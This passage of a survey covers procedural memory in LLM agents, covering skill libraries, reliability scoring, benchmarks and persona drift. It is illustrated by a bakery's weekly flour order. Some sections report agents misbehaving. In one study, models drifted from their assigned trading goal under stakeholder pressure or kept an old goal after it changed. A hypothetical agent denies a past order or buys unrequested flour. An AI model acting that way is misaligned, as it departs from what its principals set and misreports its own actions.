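| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Ouyang and colleagues ran the 187 shopping tasks with and without memories drawn from failed runs. Including failed runs raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7% and lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. The differences are six tasks and four tasks, so chance could explain them. Agent Workflow Memory's drop makes sense, though, because an agent that is given a failed run as a workflow is likely to repeat the failure.

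The judging model was about 73% accurate. In simulations, success rates changed little when the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. A bakery can judge success more reliably by checking whether the mill confirmed the order. ReasoningBank only adds entries, so a strategy that mentions Mill A would stay in memory after the mill closes.

Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, compared full trajectories with scripts, which are short general instructions that a model writes from them. They tested both on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With GPT-4o, the results were:

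| Memory | Success, development tasks | Success, test tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 42.1% | 23.8 |
| Scripts | 66.7% | 56.4% | 18.5 |
| Trajectories | 67.2% | 74.3% | 16.5 |
| Both | 87.1% | 77.9% | 15.0 |

In the paper's own results, trajectories beat scripts on the test tasks by 8 to 18 points with all three models, although the paper concludes that scripts generalise better to those tasks. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that a procedure should keep a link to at least one run that shows it in use.

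Memory was less helpful for meeting strict requirements. On TravelPlanner, where agents must plan itineraries within limits such as a budget, GPT-4o's score for meeting those limits fell from 12.9 without memory to 9.8 with both forms of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell, but Qwen2.5-72B's rose. One possible reason for the drops is that a plan resembling an earlier success can still exceed the new trip's budget.

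When a procedure leads to a failure, Memp can give the model the procedure and the failed run and have it revise the text in place. The other policies added every run or only the successful ones. By the last group of tasks, revision was 0.7 points ahead of the next best policy and took 14 fewer steps. But revising after a single failure is risky, because the procedure may be fine and the mill's website may have been down that morning.

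### How MACLA builds a procedure

MACLA guards against overreacting to one failure by counting how often each procedure has worked. Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, use a small model, Llama-2-7B, whose weights never change. All the learning goes into a library of up to 200 procedures, which the system builds in three steps:

1. The model reads a trajectory and marks where each sub-task starts and ends. A run that puts chilled lettuce on a counter has a cooling segment and a placing segment.
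2. For each segment, the model writes a goal, preconditions, steps and postconditions. The preconditions come from what the agent observed before the segment, and the postconditions from what it observed at the end. Placeholders replace particular objects, so a cooling procedure learned on potatoes and apples also works for lettuce.
3. The program computes an embedding of the goal and conditions. If an existing procedure has a similarity above 0.85, it merges the two.

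MACLA reduced 2,851 ALFWorld trajectories to 187 procedures. It also joins procedures that often succeed in sequence into playbooks, which specify when to continue, skip or repeat a step, or abort.

### Nine successes against one

MACLA models a procedure's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is. A new procedure starts with a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), which becomes Beta($s+1$, $f+1$) after $s$ successes and $f$ failures. Its mean is $p = (s+1)/(s+f+2)$, the same estimate TEPA uses for a record. A procedure with 9 successes and 1 failure gets $10/12 \approx 0.83$, while one with 1 success and no failures gets $2/3 \approx 0.67$. Their raw success rates, 90% and 100%, would reverse that ranking.

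The mean is one part of the score that decides which procedure the agent uses:

$$\text{score} = \text{Rel} \cdot p \cdot R - \text{Risk} \cdot (1-p) \cdot C + \lambda H.$$

Rel is the cosine similarity between the procedure and the current situation. Risk is the fraction of the procedure's past failures that happened in similar situations. The reward for success, $R$, is 1, and the penalty for failure, $C$, is 0.5. $H$, which has a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, is the entropy of the Beta distribution. It is higher when the success rate is less certain, so the last term encourages the agent to try procedures it knows little about.

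If both procedures have a relevance of 0.9, the scores are:

| | 9 successes, 1 failure | 1 success |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance × mean | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| Entropy $H$ | −0.962 | −0.193 |
| 0.1 × $H$ | −0.096 | −0.019 |
| Score if the past failure was unlike today's case | 0.654 | 0.581 |
| Score if the past failure resembled today's case | 0.570 | 0.581 |

The procedure with more past runs normally scores higher, but if its one failure happened in a situation like the current one, the penalty of 0.083 is just enough to make the new one score higher. When no procedure scores at least 0.4, the model works without one.

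The paper's appendix checks the formula on a real run but enters an entropy of −1.24 as +1.24. With the positive sign, the last term favours well-tested procedures and discourages exploration. It is unclear which sign was used for the published results.

### Contrasting successes with failures

Once a procedure has at least three successes and three failures, the model compares the two groups. It adds preconditions that the successes shared, rules out conditions typical of the failures, repairs missing or misplaced steps, and extends the postconditions if runs ended too early. For example, if cooling had failed whenever the agent used an oven, the new precondition would require a cold appliance. When the runs show two distinct ways to do the task, MACLA splits the procedure into variants that inherit its success and failure counts.

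Three of each is very little evidence. Forouzandeh and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a medium-sized difference would take about 31 cases, and that three give only about a 15% chance of detecting it. They recommend 8 to 12. A bakery that orders once a week would wait months for that many failures, so one explanation from the owner is more useful here than any statistical contrast.

### MACLA's results

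The most informative comparison is with IPR, which starts from the same Llama-2-7B but trains its weights using scores for individual steps:

| Benchmark | MACLA | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen tasks | 87.2 | 70.3 |
| ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 90.3 | 74.7 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| InterCodeSQL (database queries) | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| TravelPlanner, common-sense score | 83.3 | – |

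MACLA is far ahead of IPR on household tasks and slightly behind it on shopping and database queries. MACLA's reported average of 78.1 includes TravelPlanner, for which IPR has no result. On the four results they share, MACLA averages 76.8 and IPR 69.4. MACLA's TravelPlanner figure also leaves out the hard constraints, on which memory lowered the scores of two of the three models tested in Memp.

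Forouzandeh and colleagues take the higher score on unseen tasks as a sign that the procedures generalise. The two groups together had only 274 test tasks, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. The large lead over IPR on unseen tasks is better evidence that the procedures generalise.

Success on unseen tasks fell from 90.3% to 81.2% without the reliability counts and scoring, to 78.4% without the playbooks, and to 85.7% without the repairs based on contrasting successes with failures. The counting and the playbooks therefore contribute more than the repairs.

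MACLA reportedly built its library in 56 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 44.8 hours of processor time to train IPR. That would mean segmenting about 51 trajectories a second, so the figure may leave out some of the model calls. Even if building the library took an hour, it would still take much less time than training IPR.

When its library reaches the 200-procedure limit, MACLA drops procedures according to their reliability, frequency and recency of use. It could therefore lose a procedure for a rare event, such as a week when a mill's site is down, because the agent hardly ever needs it.

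### Skill-Pro's check before a rewrite

MACLA puts its repairs into use and relies on later counts to expose bad ones. Skill-Pro tests a rewritten skill first. A model reviews a batch of runs that used the old skill $\omega$, suggests changes to each of its three parts, and writes several candidates. For each candidate $\omega'$, the program goes back through the recorded actions and computes

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega')}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)},$$

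where $\pi$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ with that skill in its prompt. It multiplies each ratio by the action's advantage, which measures how much better than usual the run went from that point on. It also limits how much credit a large change in probability can earn. The best candidate enters the library if its average score is above zero.

Suppose that the batch has one good action with an advantage of +0.4 and one bad action with −0.4. If the new wording raises the probability of the good one from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of the bad one from 0.5 to 0.4, the average is

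$$\frac{1.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times (-0.4)}{2} = 0.08,$$

and the candidate passes. The check needs no new runs, which is a real advantage when each run buys flour. But it can't assess an action that the agent has never tried. A pass also doesn't prove that the rewrite is better than the original. If the batch went better than usual overall, an unchanged skill would score above zero too.

The check still made a large difference in Mastermind, a code-guessing game. Mi and colleagues report an average return of 0.606 for the full system and 0.453 without the check. Leaving the initial skills unrevised gave 0.482, so unchecked rewriting was no better than not rewriting. Using no skills gave 0.388. The final library took up only 816 tokens, which a person could read in a few minutes. Agent Workflow Memory stored about 392,000 tokens in the same comparison.

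### The weekly flour order as a procedure

Suppose that on the evening of 20 March a model distils the bakery's three successful orders into a procedure. The orders agree on every detail, so a natural result is "Every Friday, order 20 kg of flour from Mill A". Nothing in the runs shows that the mill can change. With three successes, the procedure has an estimated reliability of $4/5 = 0.8$, while a corrected version with no runs would have 0.5. Choosing by estimated reliability on 27 March would therefore select the wrong procedure. If Mill A's site still accepted orders, the mistaken order would be confirmed and counted as a fourth success.

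The supplier is a fact with its own dates and source, and the program already maintains it elsewhere. Copying it into the procedure creates a second record that the update of 17 March may miss. The procedure should instead tell the agent to look it up:

```
Name:          Weekly flour order
Start when:    The Friday timer fires.
Preconditions: The log shows no flour order for this week.
               No exception covers today, such as a holiday.
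Steps:         1. Check the flour stock and log it.
               2. Look up the quantity in the standing order.
               3. Look up the supplier for today's date, and its site.
               4. Log a new order number, then submit the order with it.
               5. Wait for the confirmation and log it.
Worked if:     The confirmation shows the mill from step 3
               and the quantity from step 2.
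If not:        Do not submit again. Tell the owner.
Based on:      Orders of 6, 13 and 20 March; message of 17 March.
Runs so far:   None in this form.
```

"Current supplier" has to mean the supplier on the date of the order, so that the same procedure selects Mill A on the 20th and Mill B on the 27th.

The model could take this too far and replace every detail with a lookup, until the procedure contained only "place the order that the owner wants". The procedure should keep the method's steps, and semantic memory should hold the facts that can change without changing the method.

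Automatic trimming can also remove too much. *SPEM* (Zhou, Kong and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a successful result and drops every step that didn't contribute to it. This removes failed logins and detours, but it could also remove a search for an existing order that found nothing. Without that search, the agent may order twice. When an attempt to reuse a procedure fails, SPEM updates only reliability statistics, so the failure wouldn't restore the missing step.

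### Text, code or the inside of the model

The flour procedure above is text. A programmer could write the same steps as code, or training could build the habit into a model.

| | Text | Code | Activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The owner can read and correct it | A programmer can read and test it | People can observe its effects but can't read it |
| Precision | The model may skip or misread a step | The computer runs it exactly, mistakes included | It makes some actions more likely |
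| Transfer | Works with any model that can follow it | Works with any agent that has the same tools | Usually tied to one model |

The first two columns follow mainly from how models and programs work, but the third needs more explanation. Activations are the numbers that a model computes in its layers while it processes text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, record them for successful and failed runs and derive a steering vector, a direction that leads from failure towards success. During a new task, the program adds it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of one layer at every token:

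$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector, built from similar past tasks, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The motivation is that agents sometimes read a written workflow and still leave out steps.

With Qwen3-8B, the average score over four benchmarks was 30.6 without memory, 36.3 with steering, 37.9 with written workflows and 41.9 with both. The ranking was the same for the other two models. Steering therefore seems more useful as a supplement to text than as a replacement. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally give. The same vector applies throughout the task, so it can't steer the agent toward checking the supplier first and submitting the order later.

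*ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) stores the text of each memory with the activations it produced, and feeds the model a selection of those activations instead of the text. A person can read the stored text but can't see which parts of it reached the model.

A procedure is hardest to correct when it is stored in the model's weights. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, note that changes to internal memory are harder to localise and may require retraining, and that internal memory offers the weakest support for audits and deletion. If the bakery had trained its model to order from Mill A, the switch on 24 March would have required retraining. If the procedure is stored as text, the switch takes one edit, or none if the procedure looks up the supplier. The duplicate check and the comparison of the confirmation with the order have exact answers, so they are better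 written as code.

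## Deciding when a stored procedure should be reused

Suppose the bakery's flour procedure included the step "enter 20 in the quantity box", because Mill B's site takes quantities in kilograms. This step would save the agent from working out the form every Friday. But if the owner asks for yeast and the agent reuses the procedure on a site that sells yeast by the case, the bakery gets 20 cases. Without the step, the procedure would be safer for yeast but less useful for flour.

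In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) call these qualities specificity (the gain on the kind of work a skill came from) and generality (the gain on other work). They built a benchmark called AFTER to measure both.

### AFTER: new tasks, models and roles

AFTER has 382 workplace tasks and 22 skills. The tasks cover six roles in technology companies, such as data scientist and project manager. Each task comes with the right skill attached, so the scores don't measure whether an agent would have chosen it.

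The first test gave 13 models each task without tools, with a prompt that contained no skill, a handcrafted skill or a broader skill written by a model. The better of the two skills raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.8 points on average, but this overstates the benefit because the better skill was picked after seeing the results. Averaging the published figures separately gives a gain of 2.7 points for the model-written skills and less than 0.1 for the handcrafted ones. Some handcrafted skills may have been too narrow. For example, the one for databases explains only how to turn one type of database file into structured text, while the model-written one covers many kinds of query. When a model revised the handcrafted skills once, completion rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points for the three models tested.

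To test generality on new tasks, Belikova and colleagues had five systems rewrite skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, using runs from either one practice task or five. The table gives the change in the percentage of checks passed:

| System | One task: practice | One task: new tasks | Five tasks: practice | Five tasks: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
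| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Memp | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

After one practice task, Memp and EvoSkill did much better on that task but gained little or nothing on new ones. Practicing on five tasks gave Hermes and Codex skills that carried over to new ones, but it didn't help Memp or EvoSkill. Varied experience therefore helps only if the system can extract what the tasks have in common.

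Variety across models also helped, with skills built from several models' runs scoring 73.1% on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from a single model's. Weaker models' runs often produced the better skills, perhaps because they contain more mistakes to learn from.

Moving a skill to a different role did the most harm. A PDF skill developed on project managers' tasks raised their score by 11.7 points, and a version developed on data scientists' tasks raised theirs by 6.2. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers use PDFs for executive summaries and data scientists extract data from them, so each version had become tied to one purpose. The result covers only one skill and two roles, so it is unclear how common this problem is. Belikova and colleagues suggest keeping a shared skill fixed and adding a short introduction for each role,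 but they haven't tested this yet.

### SkillsBench: working with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without curated skills. Contributors wrote these skills from experience or took them from public collections. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without the skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

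The 16.6-point average is the gain from a good skill on a task that suits it. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that one 87-task version shared only 79 tasks with an 86-task version.

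Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so a 7.4-point drop is a difference of four runs and could be chance. The recorded runs give better evidence that skills can do harm. Some skills prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, displaced a better approach that the model would otherwise have used, or required a tool that the agent couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend that each skill specify where it applies and include a simpler fallback.

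They also had agents write their own skills in one session and use them in a fresh one. With the same three agents, self-written skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills it had written. Unread files can't easily account for a drop of 11 points, so much of the loss with those two agents remains unexplained.

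The cause was clearer in two other runs, which used a model-written skill for calculating an object's mass. The skill included an instruction to treat the coordinates as millimetres. In both runs, the agent followed it and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept millimetres too, so the assumption was defensible, but the agent had not tested it in either run.

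AFTER's model-written skills did better partly because their text was already in the prompt, where the model couldn't overlook it. SkillsBench doesn't show that models can't write useful skills, but an agent's own skill should be tested before anyone relies on it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) sets out a more realistic comparison, in which agents choose from an installed library of skills and may also have memories of earlier work.

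### Where reuse breaks down

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, turned the same recorded runs into either a skill or a workflow memory, a cleaned-up record of the steps. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. In the paper's full results, which have five runs per task in each setting, skills beat no memory by a wider margin, averaging about 11 points across all settings with both agents tested.

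Fang and colleagues found the opposite on short household tasks, where full trajectories worked better than scripts a model wrote from them. Records of longer computer tasks contain more detours and failed commands, so condensing them is more useful. Jiang and colleagues also seem to have tested on the same tasks that produced the source runs, so the gains measure how well skills help an agent repeat a job.

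A model also classified how each skill affected its run. In 65.7% of cases the skill mainly provided a reliable order of steps or checks, and in only 4.5% did it supply knowledge that the agent lacked. The failures fall at different stages of reuse:

| Stage | How reuse fails | Evidence, or the test it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The record includes detours and failed attempts | Agents ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with workflow memory and 4.4% with skills |
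| Retrieval | Similar skills hide the right one | Embedding search ranked a right skill first 70.5% of the time among 5 similar skills, and 53.4% among 100 |
| Invocation | The agent ignores the skill or follows it mechanically | This happened in 10.0% of runs with skills |
| Transfer | The steps depend on the agent software that produced them | Try the skill in the new software, for example by moving it from Codex to Gemini CLI |
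| Abstraction | A general procedure doesn't correct a wrong approach to this task | Faulty algorithms accounted for 7.4% of runs with skills and 8.3% without |

Poor retrieval didn't always lead to failure. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate changed only from 36.4% to 39.3%. This is less reassuring for the bakery, where an agent following the wrong procedure could make a purchase.

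Whether the source runs succeeded mattered more. In all six combinations of agent and benchmark, skills distilled from five successful runs beat no memory by 11 to 29 points, while skills distilled from five failed runs did worse than no memory by 2 to 11 points. Failed runs are still useful alongside successful ones if the model writing the skill is given each run's outcome. With a skill distilled from three successes and two failures, Gemini CLI succeeded 74.6% of the time on one benchmark when the outcomes were provided and 40.0% when they weren't.

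### Remembering the person and the procedure

Whether a procedure applies can also depend on the person. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PraxisMemBench, which tests whether an assistant can remember both facts about a user and how to carry out tasks. It follows 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each. A task might require the assistant to remember a user's new diet and how that user posts announcements, though the request mentions neither. Of the 360 tasks that involve acting, 303 need both kinds of memory.

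These are some of the results, in percent, for tasks that use applications:

| Memory | Personal score | Procedural score | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37.8 | 46.5 | 22.4 |
| Hermes | 37.2 | 54.5 | 26.3 |
| MemOS | 29.5 | 56.3 | 19.1 |
| Mem0 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 12.4 |
| OpenClaw | 20.6 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| PraxisMem, the researchers' system | 63.5 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| Correct memories supplied | 90.4 | 94.0 | 83.9 |

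Systems that score well on procedures tend to score well on personal facts too, but not always. Across the 11 existing systems and search methods, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical orders. Hermes came second on both and OpenClaw last on both, but Mem0 came fourth on procedures and tenth on personal facts.

An agent with both kinds of memory can still fail if it doesn't connect them. Qin and colleagues built a system with a separate store for each kind. It completed about 84.6% of the required steps and checks when a task needed only one kind of memory, and 77.9% when personal facts changed which actions were possible or suitable. The second group of tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the separate stores may not explain the whole drop. In an audit of three other systems, the share of memory failures that involved a missing or wrong connection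 rose from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones.

PraxisMem did best, but Qin and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's separate training set, with the correct memories as a guide. A designer can also write the connection into the procedure. The flour procedure, for example, includes a step in which the agent looks up the supplier for today's date.

### How a flawed run spreads its errors

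*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve similar past runs and use them as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If the new run is saved too, the store contains two bad examples, and a later search is more likely to find one.

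Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for saving runs, using GPT-4o mini. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. Their success rates were:

| What the program saves | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
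| Runs that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of copied errors by rerunning the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the program saved every run or relied on a model's approval, but gradually closed with the strict check.

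Deleting bad examples also depends on a good judge. One rule removed an example after several uses if the runs that used it scored poorly on average. With the strict check, this rule raised success on health records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a model as judge, it lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes rated good examples as bad.

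The bakery's program should save a run as an example only if the run passes the flour procedure's own test of success, which compares the mill and the quantity with the records. A confirmation alone isn't a strict enough check.

### From admission to retirement

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) treats a skill library as a store that needs continuing maintenance, with enough history to undo a change. The evidence above suggests a test at each point in a procedure's life:

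| Decision | Evidence needed | For the flour order |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | At least one verified success, with any failures labelled | The orders of 6, 13 and 20 March |
| Admit | Better results than without the procedure on fresh cases, including some where it shouldn't apply | Mock sessions for 20 March, 27 March and Good Friday end with Mill A, Mill B and no order |
| Adopt a new version | A clear gain on the same cases, with no new serious failure | It handles a new login page and still passes the earlier cases |
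| Roll back | The new version fails a case that the old one passes | The new version orders twice |
| Retire | The agent does as well without it, or the job has ended | The owner starts buying flour in person |
| Remove as harmful | Results are reliably worse with it, or its text causes a serious error | It names Mill A as the permanent supplier |

The agent should practise on a mock ordering site before the procedure is admitted, since a bakery can't let it make dozens of mistaken purchases while it learns. Even after 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$ at 95% confidence, so the flour order's coded checks should stay in place after admission.

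To judge whether a procedure helps, a program has to compare runs with and without it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this while training a model, by randomly withholding skills during repeated attempts at the same task. If three of four attempts succeed with a skill and one of four without it, the estimated benefit is $u = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The program averages these differences over many tasks and gives recent ones more weight, because the model changes as it learns.

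A benefit near zero can mean that the skill is useless or that the model no longer needs it. The program therefore also tracks $m$, the success rate when it withholds the skill. After a minimum number of comparisons, it applies two rules:

$$\text{remove if } u + \lambda\,\mathrm{SE}(u) < 0,$$
$$\text{retire if } u \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ m - \lambda\,\mathrm{SE}(m) \ge m_0.$$

SE is the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the program is. The threshold $m_0$ is at least the model's usual success rate without skills on that type of task, so an easy task doesn't make a skill look unnecessary. A retired skill can return if the model starts failing again, but a harmful one stays removed. The bakery could run the same comparison on its mock site whenever it changes models.

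Neither rare use nor a few weeks of poor results is a good reason to retire a procedure. *SkillForge* (2026) requires a proven skill to be moved to a lower status before it can be retired. But both changes can happen in the same update, so the rule gives less protection than it seems to. A designer could require new evidence after the first change before allowing the second.

Rolling back requires a record of each version. The software behind AFTER stores every version with a link to its predecessor, the runs that led to the change and its test results. A new version replaces the current one only if it outperforms it by a set margin on separate tasks, and the software keeps rejected versions. *SkillWiki* (2026) followed one skill from release through repair to archiving in a similar system, but didn't measure whether this improved agents' work.

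A rollback can't undo orders already placed, but the program should stop using runs of the faulty version as examples. The rollback should not change stored facts, so if the bakery decides in April to restore the 20 March version of the procedure, the agent should still order from Mill B.

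## Keeping behaviour consistent from one session to the next

On Friday 27 March, the bakery's agent might have the right supplier in memory and a well-tested ordering procedure, and still behave differently than it did with the owner a week earlier. It might deny having placed the last order, or buy premium flour because a mill's site advertised it. Such inconsistencies have different causes, and a record of events prevents only some of them.

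### Five kinds of consistency

Luo and colleagues separate consistency of state, which covers an agent's picture of its situation and its persona, from consistency of goals. A finer division makes testing easier:

| Kind | Test question for the bakery | What a record of events supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement about past events | Who supplied the order of 20 March, asked in two sessions a week apart? | The answer, if the program finds it |
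| Kept commitments | With no reminder, does the order of 27 March go to Mill B? | The promise and its date, but not the action |
| Stable goals | After several advertisements for premium flour, does the agent still buy what the owner asked for? | The wording of the goal, along with any past departures from it |
| Stable manner or role | Does "who am I talking to?" get the same answer in March and April? | Examples of the manner, which the instructions have to set |
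| Stable judgement | If the evidence is the same, does the agent give the same advice on storing flour whether or not it remembers the owner's opinion? | The evidence behind earlier advice, and opinions that can bias new advice |

An agent can break a commitment even when it is written down. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), models told 100 stories based on film synopses while users tried to derail them. A ledger tracked the established facts, and a list held the commitments the story had to keep. Even with the best model, GPT-5.2, only 42% of runs survived 20 turns, and the most common failure was contradicting an established fact. An owner who isn't trying to confuse the agent should see fewer failures.

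An agent can also lose a commitment well before it is due. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) tests agents with side questions about their commitments, because finishing a task doesn't show whether the agent kept them. The bakery's owner could likewise ask on 25 March where Friday's order will go.

### When past behaviour pulls against the goal

A record of an agent's past actions can make it drift from its assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models traded shares in a simulation with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to cut emissions. Drift was roughly the fraction of money in investments that went against the assigned goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift.

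The newer models then took over partway through GPT-4o-mini's runs, with the record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

A second test changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps and left each model's own record in its context. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one. The test ran in one continuous context, but a program that reloads old transcripts into a later session recreates the same situation.

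### ContextEcho: measuring persona drift

Persona drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned character or role. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured it using 57 long sessions that people donated from real work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main comparison tested 23 models from 10 organisations on a single Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps. A separate analysis covered all 57 sessions with fewer models.

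Asking an agent about itself during a task could change what it does next, so the researchers copied the context at 12 points in the session, added a question to each copy, and discarded the copy after the reply. In one question, they asked the model for its favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model trained as an assistant tends to reply that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may choose Python.

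A judge model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The same model also answered after reading meaningless filler of the same length, to separate the effect of the session's content from the effect of a long prompt. For a set of questions $P$, the drift gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(J_p^{\text{filler}} - J_p^{\text{session}}\right),$$

where $J_p$ is the score on question $p$. In one case, a model scored 3 on the language question after the filler and 0 after the session. If its scores on the other four questions in the main set had been equal, its gap at that point would have been $3/5 = 0.6$.

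Averaged over the session, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed close to zero, so you can't use a model's developer to predict how much it will drift. Some newer models still drift. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

Claude had produced the session that all 23 models read, so for most of them the test measured the influence of another model's transcript. Across the 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165, and five judge models disagreed about whether it was positive or negative. Simple counts of hedging phrases and stated preferences are better evidence, since they need no judge and showed the same shift in the main session.

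The drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, shifted the answers about as much as the original session in order. The models seem to have been responding to the kind of text in their context rather than to a long shared history.

### What reduced the drift, and what it cost

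Compressing the context made no meaningful difference to the gap. Over 169 occasions when the software replaced older messages with a summary, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the margin of 0.08 that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no change.

Inserting a short reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better. The reminder was an exchange that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and showed it a one-line command as a sample reply. Scores rose to near the maximum for nearly all the models. However, the reminder contains the answer to a question about preferences, which makes the result less impressive. In separate tests of whether replies kept to a required format, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona helped just as much.

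Drift did most harm when a program needed a reply in an exact form. A mill's ordering system, for example, may reject a reply that opens with a greeting, whereas a bakery owner can put up with an agent that likes Python. When models were told to output only one command, the Anthropic models in the main comparison broke the rule more often after reading the session. Several other models kept to the rule but wrote replies ten or more times longer. Newer models often kept to strict formats even after reading the session. When the models were using tools, the session's context improved their next call because it contained the file names and errors that the task needed.

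Roles that differ more from a model's usual manner are harder to hold. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judge models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. These are the effects of different prompts on the rate of decline, once they could start to work:

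| What the program adds to the prompt | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| A general reminder to stay in role | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role | 35–38% |
| A correction written for the behaviour that has drifted | 87% |

None of these methods stopped the drift. The comparison also favoured the last method, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the same ratings that decided the result. Intervening only when drift appeared worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, so a designer can start with the simpler option of sending the full role at regular intervals.

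### A stored persona that the agent no longer speaks as

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns and found that each model settled into a characteristic style regardless of the topic. An assigned persona has to keep an agent from reverting to its model's default style.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates why a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped behaving as Paul in February 2026. A timer had been waking the agent for routine checks, known as heartbeats. When its user greeted it on Discord, it referred to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could send messages there.

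The persona went missing because the software sent it with the command that started a session but not with the commands that resumed one. In a test, the system prompt, the part of the input reserved for standing instructions, shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. The instructions for the heartbeats and the information about Discord were also missing. The first guess had been that repeated heartbeats crowded out the persona, but replaying the incident with the persona in the system prompt produced no failures in 46 attempts.

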